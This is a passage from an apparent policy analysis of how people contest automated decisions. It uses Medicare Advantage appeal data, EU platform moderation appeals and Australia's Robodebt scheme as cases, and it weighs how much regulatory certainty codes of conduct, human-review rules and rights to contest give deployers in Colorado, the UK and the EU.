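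Teachers in Houston, Texas, contested their automated performance scores by claiming a violation of due process. Their school district rated them with a secret statistical model, owned by a software company, that estimated how much each teacher had improved pupils' test results. Teachers with low scores could lose their jobs. The district told teachers that it couldn't correct a single score because it would have to pay for a new analysis of the whole district, which might change everyone else's score. In 2017 a federal judge allowed the due process claim to go to trial because the teachers had no meaningful way to check that their scores were right. The district settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers on the basis of scores they couldn't verify. The teachers could use this route because their employer was a public body, whereas the American constitution's guarantee of due process doesn't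 bind private companies.

### Remedies and who enforces them

The obvious remedy for the applicant with 58 points is for the employer to reverse the decision and move them to the interview list. This is quick and easy if the list is still open. Once the employer has filled the jobs, reversal would mean taking a job from someone who did nothing wrong. Benefits are different because an agency can pay a claimant it wrongly refused without taking money from another claimant.

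The applicant can get compensation later, but has to prove a loss, because a breach of the GDPR alone isn't enough. Suppose 300 suitable people are interviewed for 100 jobs paying £21,000 a year. The applicant lost roughly a one in three chance of a job, worth about £7,000 over the first year minus whatever they earned elsewhere, and a lawyer could easily cost more than that.

Neither remedy helps other people affected by the same fault. If one review shows that the tool misreads career breaks, the employer could fix it and rescore all 9,500 refused applicants in minutes, but none of the contest rights in the first table clearly requires it to. Regulators can order changes under the GDPR, and EU law lets approved organisations sue on behalf of many people at once. Colorado's Act doesn't specify whether a deployer that uses its 60 days to fix a violation must extend the fix to people it has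 already rejected.

Public enforcement suits faults of this kind because a regulator can demand records that applicants would never see, but the regulator needs enough staff. Colorado's legislature gave the Department of Law $46,190 for the first year, assuming the Act would require 0.4 of a full-time post. A court order from April 2026 currently suspends enforcement. The National Law Review reports that xAI and the Attorney General jointly requested the order that month in a lawsuit over the earlier law.

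The Act creates no new right for individuals to sue, so an applicant who never receives the disclosure can only complain to the state. Applicants can still bring existing discrimination claims, in which the court divides fault between developer and deployer. A contract generally can't shift that fault from one to the other. If a court awarded $50,000 and found the developer 60% at fault, the developer would owe $30,000. An applicant who sued only the employer might recover just the other $20,000.

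American credit law shows how private lawsuits can address errors that affect thousands of people. For wilful violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act, people can claim between $100 and $1,000 without proving how much they lost, which makes it worthwhile for lawyers to bring a case for a large group. Sergio Ramirez brought such a case after a car dealer refused to sell to him because TransUnion, a credit bureau, had flagged him as a possible match for someone on a government list of terrorists and criminals. TransUnion had compared only first and last names. The group had 8,185 members, all with the same kind of alert on file. In 2021 the US Supreme Court allowed only 1,853 of them to claim damages over the alerts, because TransUnion had sent only their reports to other businesses. In the court's view, the alerts hadn't yet harmed the other 6,332.

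## How often people appeal and what appeals correct

A right to contest corrects only the decisions that people challenge. Three shares determine how many wrong refusals it puts right:

share corrected = share of people told × share of those who appeal × share of those appeals that succeed

Suppose a system wrongly refuses 1,000 people. If 90% of them know about the decision, 10% of those appeal and 80% of the appeals succeed, then 900 people know, 90 appeal and 72 win, which leaves 928 people wrongly refused.

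The appeal rate matters most in this example because the other two shares are already high. Telling everyone would correct 8 more mistakes, and a reviewer who never missed a good appeal would correct 18 more. Raising the appeal rate from 10% to 20% would correct 72 more.

### Appeals in American health insurance

Some of the best figures on appeals come from Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of Medicare, the US public health insurance for older people. Doctors need the insurer's approval before providing many treatments, a requirement called prior authorisation. Insurers fully or partly refused 4.1 million requests in 2024, or 7.7% of the total, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) by KFF, a health policy research organisation. Patients and their doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals, and insurers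 at least partly reversed 80.7% of the appealed refusals. That makes about 380,000 reversals, or 9% of all refusals.

KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that the six largest Medicare Advantage insurers reversed 67% of the refusals that people appealed in 2025. This figure leaves out urgent requests and smaller insurers, so it doesn't necessarily mean that appeals have become harder to win. It also can't replace the 2024 figures in the formula, because insurers didn't have to publish how many people appealed.

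Appeal rates and success rates both vary a lot with the kind of decision. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), by the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG), covers requests to 19 insurers in June 2024 for a place in a skilled nursing facility, where patients recover after a hospital stay. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) examines the other extreme, plans that people buy on HealthCare.gov, the federal insurance marketplace. Its figures concern bills for treatment the patient has already had.

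| Decision | Refusals appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Refusals reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, prior authorisation, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9% |
| Medicare Advantage, nursing facility places, June 2024 | 18% | 95% | 17% |
| Traditional Medicare, prior authorisation, 2022 | 6.4% | 28.7% | 2% |
| HealthCare.gov plans, bills for treatment, 2024 | 0.3% | About 34% | 0.1% |

The last column is a percentage of all refusals, right and wrong, so it isn't the "share corrected" in the formula. Nobody knows how many of the refusals were wrong.

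### How far software made these refusals

Insurers say people make every final refusal. According to KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026), federal rules require a health professional to review any Medicare Advantage refusal on medical grounds, and forbid insurers to rely on an algorithm that ignores the patient's circumstances. KFF also cites a survey of 93 insurance companies in which 84% used AI or machine learning. They used it for many tasks, so the survey doesn't show how much these tools affect refusals.

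The most detailed evidence is in *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. The staff obtained more than 280,000 pages of documents from the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers. In early 2021 one of them, UnitedHealthcare, tested a model that approved some requests automatically and sent the rest to its staff. Cases were processed faster, and refusals increased. In its minutes, the company attributed the extra refusals to evidence that the original reviewers had missed, which may be true. UnitedHealthcare's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022, while it was automating more of the process, but the timing doesn't prove that the software caused the rise.

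The best-known tool is nH Predict, which uses the records of similar patients to estimate how much care a patient will need. It belongs to naviHealth, which UnitedHealthcare's parent bought in 2020. In a 2019 case, it projected that a patient would need 16.6 days of care, and according to the patient's lawyer, naviHealth refused further cover on the 17th day. A company spokesperson, quoted in Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, said the tool only guides care planning and doesn't make coverage decisions. Two senators from the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) wrote to UnitedHealthcare in July that insurers' staff may have been pressured to follow the machine's recommendations.

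The Medicare Advantage figures therefore cover refusals made with and without the influence of software, in unknown proportions. If the insurers are right, few or none of these refusals were solely automated.

### Disputes over social media moderation

Online platforms rely much more openly on software to remove posts and suspend accounts. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives users a right to complain to the platform, which must not use software alone to decide the complaint. In the DSA's first two years, users contested 165 million decisions and platforms reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Platforms make billions of these decisions a year, so users contested only a small fraction.

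The reversal rate may be rising. *DSA appeals do they work*, a post on a personal blog, adds up the largest platforms' reports for the second half of 2025 and finds that the platforms reversed their decisions at least in part in 17.7 million of 45.3 million complaints, or 39%. But those are the platforms' own figures, and Google Search reported another 17.8 million complaints without giving the results.

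A user can also take the dispute to an independent body that the platform pays for. One of these bodies, Appeals Centre Europe, decided 10,285 disputes in a year, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). It was able to review the content in 2,907 of them, and it disagreed with the platform in 59% of those. In the other 7,378, the platform hadn't supplied the content, so the centre found for the user by default. Users won 88% of the disputes overall, mostly because of these default decisions.

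The platforms don't have to obey these rulings. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports that people who complained to User Rights, a similar body in Berlin, got what they wanted 69% of the time for TikTok, 53% for LinkedIn and below 7% for Meta's platforms. Two of the article's authors work for User Rights, which has an interest in platforms complying, but that wouldn't explain such a large gap between TikTok and Meta.

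Where a ruling isn't binding, the formula needs a fourth share, the proportion of successful appeals that the deployer acts on. If the deployer acts on half of them, the 72 corrections in the example fall to 36.

### Why an overturn rate is not an error rate

People who appeal aren't a random sample of those refused, so the 80.7% doesn't mean that four in five Medicare Advantage refusals are wrong. A doctor who is sure that the insurer has made a mistake is more likely to appeal than one who half expected a refusal, so appealed refusals are probably wrong more often than unchallenged ones.

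How much this matters depends on the 3.6 million refusals that nobody appealed. The table shows three guesses about them, with the simplifying assumption that every appeal reached the right result.

| Share of unappealed refusals that were wrong | Share of all refusals that were wrong | Share of wrong refusals that appeals corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 80.7%, as among the appeals | 81% | 11.5% |
| 20% | 27% | 34% |
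| 5% | 14% | 68% |

The same overturn rate can thus occur whether a system's refusals are nearly always wrong or usually right, and whether appeals correct a ninth of the mistakes or two-thirds of them.

Not every reversal corrects an error. KFF points out that the first request may have lacked documents, so the insurer could have been right to refuse it on the information it had, though the patient still has to wait. Insurers may also give in to avoid a further dispute. When a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own refusal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer. This doesn't happen in Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, or in marketplace plans. In 2025, insurers reversed 67% of appealed refusals in Medicare Advantage, compared with 47% in Medicaid and 43% in marketplace plans.

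A low overturn rate is just as ambiguous. HHS OIG's companion study, *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*, found that insurers' overturn rates for inpatient rehabilitation ranged from 14% to 86%. The insurer at 14% may wrongly deny few requests, or it may rarely reverse its wrong denials on appeal.

A high overturn rate can still signal a problem with the original decisions. Insurers reversed 97% of naviHealth's nursing facility refusals when patients appealed. Even if patients appealed only the strongest cases, a rate that high is hard to reconcile with careful first decisions. Measuring the actual error rate requires rechecking a random sample of refusals that nobody contested.

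### Who appeals

Some people don't appeal because they don't know they can. In a 2023 KFF survey, only 40% of insured adults believed they had a legal right to appeal a refusal to a government agency or an independent medical expert. The figure was 58% for people with Medicare, 45% for Medicaid and 34% for marketplace plans. Medicaid is for people on low incomes, so awareness doesn't simply rise with income. But the Commonwealth Fund, a health research foundation, found in *Unforeseen Health Care Bills and Coverage Denials by Health Insurers in the U.S.* (2024) that fewer than half of people who suspected a billing error challenged it. The most common reason for not challenging it was not knowing that they could, especially among younger people and those on low incomes.

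Appeal statistics don't record education, so the evidence on it is more indirect. A quarter of insured adults told KFF that they had difficulty with the terms their insurer uses. Such difficulty presumably deters people with less schooling more than others.

Sick people have more to gain from an appeal but less energy to make one. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post-Acute Care* suggests that they also face more refusals. The inspector general found that insurers refused skilled nursing care to 40% of the nursing home residents who requested it, but to 11% of other patients. Many of those residents would struggle to appeal without a relative or staff member to do it for them.

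How much is at stake and whether patients have help probably explain much of the variation in appeal rates. People contest refusals of nursing facility stays more often than most, perhaps because a stay costs Medicare about $16,000 on average and a hospital or doctor can file the appeal. At Kaiser, which generally runs its own hospitals, people appealed 1.6% of refusals, compared with 19.9% at CVS. Doctors tied to an insurer may be less likely to challenge it, although Kaiser's doctors may also have less to dispute.

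An accessible channel also helps people appeal. Appeals Centre Europe, which is free for users, began taking disputes about suspended accounts in June 2025, and they quickly became its largest category. AI tools that draft appeal letters from a patient's records could have a bigger effect, because they reduce the work of appealing. They would make both weak and strong appeals easier, so the overturn rate could fall even as appeals corrected more mistakes.

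### Robodebt

Appeals might correct more than these figures show if each successful appeal led the deployer to repair the system. Australia's Robodebt scheme was a very large test of that idea.

Australia's welfare agency, Centrelink, bases each fortnight's benefit on what the person earned in that fortnight. Its officers had long compared people's reports with their annual tax records and investigated the differences. From 2015 the government automated this work. The software took a person's annual pay from the tax office, spread it evenly across the fortnights and compared the average with what the person had reported. If the average was higher, the person had to prove it wrong, sometimes with payslips several years old. Those who couldn't, or who never saw the letter asking them to, were given a debt. At its peak the scheme sent about 20,000 notices a week, roughly the number of cases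 officers had previously handled in a year.

Averaging a year's income over 26 fortnights gives the right answer for someone with steady pay, but not for someone whose income changes. A student might earn A$13,000 in the first half of the year, then lose the job and claim benefits for the remaining 13 fortnights, truthfully reporting no income. The software divides A$13,000 by 26 and assigns the student A$500 of income in every fortnight, including those on benefits. Under a simplified rule that cuts the benefit by 50 cents for each dollar above A$150, it calculates an overpayment of 0.5 × (500 − 150) = A$175 a fortnight, or A$2,275 in all, although the student owes nothing. People with irregular work were the most likely to move on and off benefits, so the method failed for the group it was meant to check.

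Averaging income was also unlawful, because the law required the agency to use actual fortnightly income. Government lawyers had warned of this in 2014, before the scheme began. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, reached the same conclusion in one person's case. He held that an average didn't prove that someone owed money and that the agency, not the claimant, had to prove the debt. He made five rulings of this kind that year.

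These appeals succeeded, but the government kept sending the scheme's letters to everyone else. Rulings at the tribunal's first level were private and didn't bind the agency in other cases. The government could have appealed Carney's rulings to the next level, which published its decisions, but it didn't.

The courts took longer. Madeleine Masterton sued in the Federal Court in February 2019 with help from Victoria Legal Aid, but the agency then cancelled her debt, leaving the judge little to decide. Victoria Legal Aid brought a second case for Deanna Amato. In November 2019 the government conceded that her debt had no lawful basis, and the court declared it invalid. That month the government stopped raising debts from averages alone, two years and eight months after Carney's first ruling.

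In the same month, the law firm Gordon Legal filed a class action, a single lawsuit on behalf of a whole group, which covered the people who had never appealed. The government promised refunds in May 2020, while the case was pending, and settled that November without admitting liability. When Justice Bernard Murphy approved the settlement in 2021, he found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. The government cancelled or repaid the debts and added A$112 million in compensation, which averaged less than A$300 for each person who had paid, before legal costs.

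It took a Royal Commission, a public inquiry with the power to compel evidence, to establish in 2023 who had known what. Its head, Catherine Holmes, called the scheme "crude and cruel" and found it neither fair nor legal. Two mothers told the inquiry that their sons had killed themselves after receiving debt demands. The Commission made 57 recommendations, including that the welfare department have a system for spotting tribunal rulings that raised wider legal problems, and that the tribunal publish more of its decisions. It also referred some individuals for possible legal action. The class action's lawyers used the Commission's evidence about what officials had known to seek more money, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million.

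Robodebt is strong evidence against the claim that individual redress corrects systems by itself. People who won at the tribunal got what the law promised them, but the agency didn't have to apply those rulings to other cases. Amato also brought an individual case, using the argument that Carney had already accepted, but hers was in a public court, and the government couldn't confine the court's declaration to her case. Her lawyers had also tried once before and were persistent. An individual ruling can stop a faulty system if it is public and somebody has to apply it to the other cases.

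### Do appeals improve the next decision?

Defenders of individual appeals reply that correcting decisions is only part of their value. An organisation that expects challenges is likely to make its initial decisions more carefully, and it can learn where the faults are from the challenges it loses.

Both points have some support. The inspector general suggested that automatic independent review gives Medicare Advantage insurers a reason to look harder at their own refusals on a first appeal. UnitedHealthcare's internal documents describe a working group set up because of frequent and successful appeals. The group aimed to make "the correct decision early in the process" and planned to collect better medical information at the start, which would have helped every patient.

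The same group also discussed using machine learning to flag cases likely to be appealed. The subcommittee's staff inferred that the company may have focused its efforts on those cases rather than on wrongful refusals in general. The documents don't settle whether it did, but a deployer that can predict who will complain has an incentive to be careful with those people and careless with the rest. That would make its overturn rate look better without helping the people least likely to appeal.

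Financial incentives also weaken the deterrent effect of appeals. Suppose an insurer wrongly refuses 100 nursing facility stays that would have cost it $16,000 each. At the rates in the inspector general's study, 18 patients appeal and 17 win. The insurer pays for those 17 stays, which it owed anyway, and keeps about $1.3 million on the other 83, minus the cost of handling appeals and of any cheaper care it provides instead. The savings affect its budget even if it never intended them. A reversal deters carelessness only if the deployer loses more than it would have paid originally, for example through a penalty or a duty to reopen other cases.

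Appeal results can reveal faults, as they did with nursing facility refusals. Appeals Centre Europe has also found patterns. It disagreed with platforms in 70% of the cases it reviewed where they had left up content that users had reported as hate speech. Robodebt appeals produced the same kind of information, but the department ignored it.

### Making one appeal count for many people

Publishing outcomes makes a pattern harder to ignore, but many American insurers now have to post their yearly refusal and reversal rates only as percentages for all treatments together. An insurer that reports reversing 0% of appeals may have rejected all of them or received none. The inspector general could single out nursing facilities and naviHealth only because it had records of individual requests that listed the type of care and the contractor. It has asked the agency that runs Medicare to collect such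 records regularly, but the agency has not clearly accepted or rejected the idea.

The EU requires more of platforms, which must publish moderation data at least once a year, or twice a year if they are very large. The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity on content moderation* (2026) covers the first reports in a common format. A useful report on an employer's hiring tool would give the number of refusals, appeals and reversals, the reason for each reversal and what the employer changed afterwards.

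A duty to reopen similar cases would do more for the people affected. In the opening example, suppose that 300 of the 1,000 wrong refusals share a single cause, such as misread career breaks. About 22 of the 72 successful appeals would involve it. If the deployer then had to find and redo every decision with the same fault, it would correct all 300. With the 50 refusals corrected through other appeals, the total would rise from 72 to 350 without anyone else having to appeal.

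The duty to reopen other files should apply only when a reversal reveals a fault that could recur, such as a wrong data source or an unlawful rule. Deployers would reasonably object to reopening thousands of files because a reviewer changed their mind about one applicant. But the deployer would normally decide whether a fault is general, and it has an incentive to call it a one-off, so a regulator or tribunal should be able to decide instead.

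Winning an appeal may not settle the matter. The senators asked UnitedHealthcare how many patients it had refused again after they won an appeal over the same or similar care, and how soon patients who had overturned one notice ending their coverage received another.

Collective claims reach people who would never appeal. Australian class actions include everyone in the group unless they opt out, so the Robodebt action covered victims who had paid without objecting as well as those who had contested their debts. In the formula, this raises the appeal rate from a few per cent to nearly 100 per cent.

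But class actions are slow, and the claimants need evidence that the deployer holds. In November 2023, families of Medicare Advantage patients filed a proposed class action alleging that UnitedHealth and naviHealth used nH Predict to refuse care in breach of their insurance contracts. In March 2026, the two sides were still arguing over which documents the companies had to hand over (order in *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*, U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026). Collective claims work better for debts, which a government can refund with interest, than for rehabilitation that a patient needed in the weeks after leaving hospital.

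## What regulatory certainty is and how much each tool gives

Appeals and class actions settle what the law required years after the deployer acted. An employer that is about to buy a screening tool wants to know beforehand. How well it can predict this depends on the answers to four questions:

1. Scope: does the rule apply to me?
2. Content: what must I do?
3. Safety: if I do it, am I safe from penalties and lawsuits?
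4. Stability: will the rule last as long as the tool I'm buying?

Clarity on one question doesn't make up for a mistake on another. The 16 employers that were probably making automated decisions without realising it had misjudged whether the rules applied to them, so the clarity of the safeguards hardly mattered. Germany's credit bureaus had a detailed, regulator-approved code that settled what they had to do, but they were wrong to think it made them safe.

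A rule can be certain without being lenient. France's 1978 rule for courts, for example, was clear but very strict. An organisation that complains of uncertainty may in fact object to the duty itself.

### Precise rules and open standards

The legal scholar Louis Kaplow, in *Rules versus Standards* (1992), distinguished precise rules from open standards by when someone decides what the law means. Lawmakers decide the meaning of a precise rule, such as a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, before anyone drives, while a court decides the meaning of an open standard, such as a ban on "excessive" speed, afterwards. A rule therefore takes more work to write, but a standard takes more work to use, because every driver has to guess the answer and every court has to work it out again. Precise rules are worth the extra drafting work when the same situation comes up often.

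Suppose a precise rule on human involvement costs £2 million to write and an open standard costs £200,000. Each deployer spends £100 on reading the rule, or £500 on legal advice about the standard. The rule has the lower total cost once more than 4,500 deployers have to follow it. The ICO estimates that 44,000 UK businesses make automated decisions. For that many deployers, the rule would cost £6.4 million in total and the standard £22.2 million.

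But those businesses include banks, insurers and employers, and a rule that suits credit scoring may not suit hiring. If they needed 20 different rules, the total cost would be £44.4 million and the open standard would be cheaper. Precise rules also make it easier for a business to obey the letter of a rule while ignoring its purpose.

A numerical threshold can still leave doubt about which businesses a rule covers. California's rules apply to businesses with revenue above roughly $28 million, but Zweifel-Keegan noted that on 20 November the state had not yet published the exact figure for 2027. Six weeks before the start date, a business near the revenue threshold and below the other two thresholds couldn't tell whether it had to comply.

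Laws and codes can each contain both open standards and precise rules. Microsoft's contract with its business customers requires "appropriate" human oversight, an open standard, while American law gives a card company 30 days to acknowledge a billing complaint.

### How the three tools score

A typical version of each tool gives a deployer roughly this much certainty:

| Question | Code of conduct | Human override and review | Right to contest |
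|---|---|---|---|
| Does it apply to me? | High, if voluntary | Low | Medium |
| What must I do? | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Am I safe if I do it? | Low, without a safe harbour | Medium | Low |
| Will it last? | Low | Medium | High |

An organisation can easily tell whether a voluntary code applies to it, because it knows whether it has signed. The scope of rules on human involvement is unclear because the deployer has to judge how much human involvement its own process has, and that judgement decides whether its decisions count as automated. Rights to contest a decision in the EU and the UK have the same problem. American credit law avoids it by requiring lenders to give reasons for a refusal whether a person or a machine made it.

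Codes range from exact test procedures to general statements of principle. Laws on human review list what a reviewer needs, such as training and authority, but rarely specify how much work the reviewer must do. Rights to contest a decision often come with firm deadlines, such as the 45 days Colorado allows for a review, but seldom with criteria for when the person should win.

All three tools are weakest on legal safety. An employer whose recruiters really make the decisions falls outside the EU, UK and California rules. That is valuable, but the employer can't be sure it qualifies until a regulator or court agrees. Handling a challenge to a decision properly fulfils one duty but leaves the employer liable for the decision itself, for example under discrimination law.

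Company codes of conduct are less stable than legal rules because a company can rewrite its own code at any time. European law has restricted solely automated decisions since 1995, although Britain changed its version in February 2026. Americans have been able to dispute their credit files since the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970.

### Do codes give certainty cheaply?

The argument that they do has three premises:

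1. A code is concrete, so organisations know what to do.
2. It protects the organisations that follow it.
3. Its authors can update it quickly and easily.

Some codes are concrete, but the White House commitments included a promise to "protect children" without saying how. Making a code concrete takes the same work that makes a precise rule hard to write, though an industry may do that work better than a legislature because it has to cover only one kind of decision.

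The second premise is true only when a law or a regulator makes it true. A code by itself can't stop anyone from suing.

Private codes can usually be updated often, but this makes them less stable. Suppose a code changes every January, and an employer starts work that month and takes nine months to choose a tool, test it against the code and train its recruiters. The employer can then use the tool for three months before it has to check everything again. Frequent updates suit the people who write the code, because they follow every change, better than they suit a small employer.

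The second and third premises also conflict. Once following a code protects organisations from liability, anyone who can change the code can change who is liable, so lawmakers reasonably want a say in changes. Under the GDPR, an association needs a regulator's approval for both its original code and any amendments, and the slow approval process is one reason there are so few of these codes. A code that gives real protection will therefore tend to be slow and expensive to change.

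Transition periods can reduce the problem. A regulator could judge each employer by the version in force when it made the decision, and give a year's notice of any new version. That keeps updates possible but makes them slower, so the third premise holds only in part.

### "Meaningful" and "commercially reasonable"

Open-ended terms such as "meaningful" attract the opposite criticism. Critics say a deployer can't tell what such a term requires, can't show that it has done enough, and can't rely on the meaning to stay the same. Each of these claims is partly right.

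Whether a person is meaningfully involved is clear at the extremes. A recruiter who spends five seconds on every rejection isn't, while one who reads each application and decides before seeing the score is. The cases in between are uncertain, and they may include many organisations. In a government survey that the ICO cites, 84% of organisations using AI said they checked its outputs, but only 67% reported significant checking. If the second group is part of the first, about 17% check outputs in some lesser way. Not all of them make decisions about people, but those that do could have meaningful human involvement or lack it.

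An employer can protect itself by doing more than any regulator is likely to ask. If three minutes per application would be enough and the employer allows five to be safe, it spends an extra 333 hours on 10,000 applications. The extra time may catch some mistakes, but the employer spends it because it doesn't know how much the regulator requires.

Open-ended terms such as "reasonable care" are more stable than their critics suggest, because the text can stay the same while courts apply it to new technology. In 1932, for example, an American court decided that reasonable care for a tugboat included having a radio. The meaning of such terms still changes, but usually one case at a time.

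Colorado's condition for a human review, "commercially reasonable", is harder to predict than "meaningful" because it depends on how many people ask for one. At ten minutes per review and $50 an hour, 100 requests would cost an employer about $830, and reviewing all 9,500 refusals would cost about $79,000. The employer has to design its procedure before it knows how many requests it will get.

Lawmakers can use a broad term and add a precise example of what satisfies it. A law might require "meaningful" human involvement and add that an employer meets the test if its reviewers record their own judgement before they see the system's score. Employers that want certainty could follow the example, and others could argue that their own method is just as good. Many would probably copy the example even where it suited them badly, but that seems a smaller problem than leaving everyone to guess what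 the law requires.

The regulator that enforces the law often has to supply such details too. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) objects to this arrangement in a different part of the GDPR, the definition of personal data, and warns against having a law's scope "defined solely by the body that enforces it". In Britain, courts must consider the ICO's statutory codes but can reach their own conclusions, which seems enough to meet the objection as long as someone can afford to go to court.

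### The price of clearer guidance in the UK

Britain replaced its ban on most solely automated decisions in February 2026, which gave deployers more freedom but also several new terms to interpret. In its draft impact assessment for guidance on the new law, the ICO reports that organisations can be unsure what counts as a decision, when a decision is solely automated and what meaningful human involvement looks like. Around half of the organisations making automated decisions in 2024, under the old law, named a lack of regulatory clarity as a challenge, so the reform isn't the only cause.

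The ICO compared four options and rated each of them red, amber or green on five criteria.

| Option | Fit with the ICO's aims | Ease of delivery | Confidence and trust | Managing risk | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Make only the most essential changes | Red | Green | Red | Red | Red |
| 2. Update the guidance for general data protection but not for law enforcement | Amber | Green | Amber | Amber | Amber |
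| 3. Clarify the key terms for both | Green | Amber | Green | Green | Green |
| 4. Also define the stages of automation and review possible compliance measures | Green | Red | Green | Green | Green |

The ICO chose option 3, saying that it had the most green ratings, although option 4 has just as many. The main difference between them is ease of delivery. Option 4 would have spelled out which degrees of human involvement count as meaningful, making it the closest of the four to a precise rule, but the ICO rejected it as too slow and demanding, for itself and for small organisations. As in Kaplow's trade-off, the ICO does less drafting and deployers will have to do more of the interpretation.

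The ICO estimates that reading the guidance will cost each organisation £111. This assumes that one senior manager, at about £35 an hour including overheads, reads the 14,184-word draft at 75 words a minute, which takes three hours and ten minutes. The ICO calls this a conservative lower bound, since several teams in a large organisation would have to read the guidance. For 44,000 businesses with one reader each, the total is about £4.9 million.

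The ICO has no monetary estimate of what clearer guidance is worth. Its impact assessment lists a saving of £4.7 million a year from a 20% cut in what businesses spend on legal advice, but a footnote says the saving comes from the legislation, not from ICO guidance. The figure is taken from the government's 2024 impact assessment of the bill that changed the law. It would nearly repay the cost of reading the guidance in the first year, but it can't be counted as a benefit of the guidance.

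The guidance could still easily be worth its cost. If an hour with a lawyer costs £300, the guidance would cover its £111 cost per reader if it saved a little over a third of readers one hour each. The ICO says it will refine its estimates after the consultation. Stability is a harder problem, because the ICO describes the guidance as an interim solution until it writes its statutory code. Once the code is published, deployers will have a second document to read and may have to change their procedures again.

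### Colorado's moving target

An employer in Colorado that tried to prepare early had to change its plans several times.

| When the employer checked | Start date | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | 1 February 2026 | Take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, assess impacts, manage risks |
| December 2025 | 30 June 2026 | The same |
| June 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Give notices and explanations, correct data, offer human review; details to follow |
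| Late November 2026 | 1 January 2027 | The same, with the details |

Governor Jared Polis signed the first act on 17 May 2024 despite reservations. In 2025, legislators failed to agree on amendments in both their regular session and a special session that Polis called partly for this purpose, as the privacy group EPIC recounts in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026). They did postpone the act to 30 June 2026, according to Braidwood, who runs the technology company GLACIS.

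Pressure on Colorado's AI Act then grew. Levi and Ghaemmaghami's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* describes sustained opposition from companies that called the requirements unworkable. President Trump criticised the act by name in an executive order in December 2025. When xAI sued the state in April 2026, the federal government asked to join the case, the first time it had done so in a challenge to a state AI law.

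Senators introduced the replacement bill on 1 May, and Polis signed it on 14 May, 47 days before the old act would have taken effect (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026, the official record of the bill). The final votes were 34 to 1 in the Senate and 57 to 6 in the House, so the new act may be more durable than the old one.

The 2026 act imposes fewer duties on organisations than the 2024 act, but also gives them less legal protection. The 2024 act presumed that a deployer had taken reasonable care if it met the act's requirements. It also gave a defence to an organisation that found and fixed its own violation while following a recognised framework for managing AI risks, such as ISO/IEC 42001 or the latest version of the framework from NIST, the US standards agency. The 2026 act removed both the duty of care and this safe harbour. An employer that had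 paid for ISO certification partly to qualify for the defence lost that defence before being able to use it.

Deployers now have only the 60-day opportunity to correct a violation, which doesn't cover knowing or repeated violations and ends in 2030. Levi and Ghaemmaghami note that penalties can reach $20,000 per violation. If an employer failed to give explanations to 9,500 refused applicants and a court counted each failure separately, the maximum would be $190 million. A penalty that large is very unlikely, but an employer can't easily estimate a likely one.

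The two acts also use different open-ended terms to limit when human review is required. The 2024 act already required appeals to allow human review "if technically feasible", although Levi and Ghaemmaghami describe the right as new. Under that test, most employers would have had to offer reviews, because a recruiter can nearly always read an application. The later act's test, whether a review is "commercially reasonable", is much less clear.

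Legislators left many details to the Attorney General, who had to settle them by 1 January 2027, the day the act takes effect. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* schedules informal comments until 13 July, a first draft on 11 August and a public hearing on 26 October. The final rules followed on 19 November, which left deployers 43 days to read them, change their software and train their reviewers.

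Business groups in technology, banking and other industries had objected to this schedule and to possible conflicts with existing laws, as Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports. For the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw asked for at least 12 months after publication, a grace period or staged dates. The Attorney General's office had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while organisations adapted. Crenshaw replied that such a statement doesn't bind the office and doesn't define those words. He also complained that the office had published no estimate of what compliance would cost. (Anyone could request a cost-benefit analysis, but only within five days of the draft rules' official publication.)

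Crenshaw is right that a promise of restraint gives little safety, since the next Attorney General can withdraw it. But the Chamber doesn't consistently favour precision in its comments. Crenshaw wanted exact definitions of punishable violations, yet objected that the draft's requirements for human review were too prescriptive. Businesses seem to want certainty about penalties and flexibility about duties, which is understandable but isn't the same as wanting regulatory certainty.

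EPIC criticised the legislation for dropping provisions such as the impact assessments and the duty to report to the Attorney General, and for exempting many industries likely to make automated decisions. In October, EPIC and two other groups called the draft rules a positive step but argued that deployers could use several provisions to escape responsibility. The Chamber and EPIC were both partly objecting to vague provisions, which can worry careful employers and also give careless ones an excuse.

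### A postponement and a stalled amendment in the EU

The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, such as hiring tools, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament approved a postponement on 16 June (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026), and the Council gave final approval on 29 June (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). Employers therefore couldn't be certain of the delay until less than five weeks before the original deadline. The requirements will now apply to hiring tools from 2 December 2027 and to systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028.

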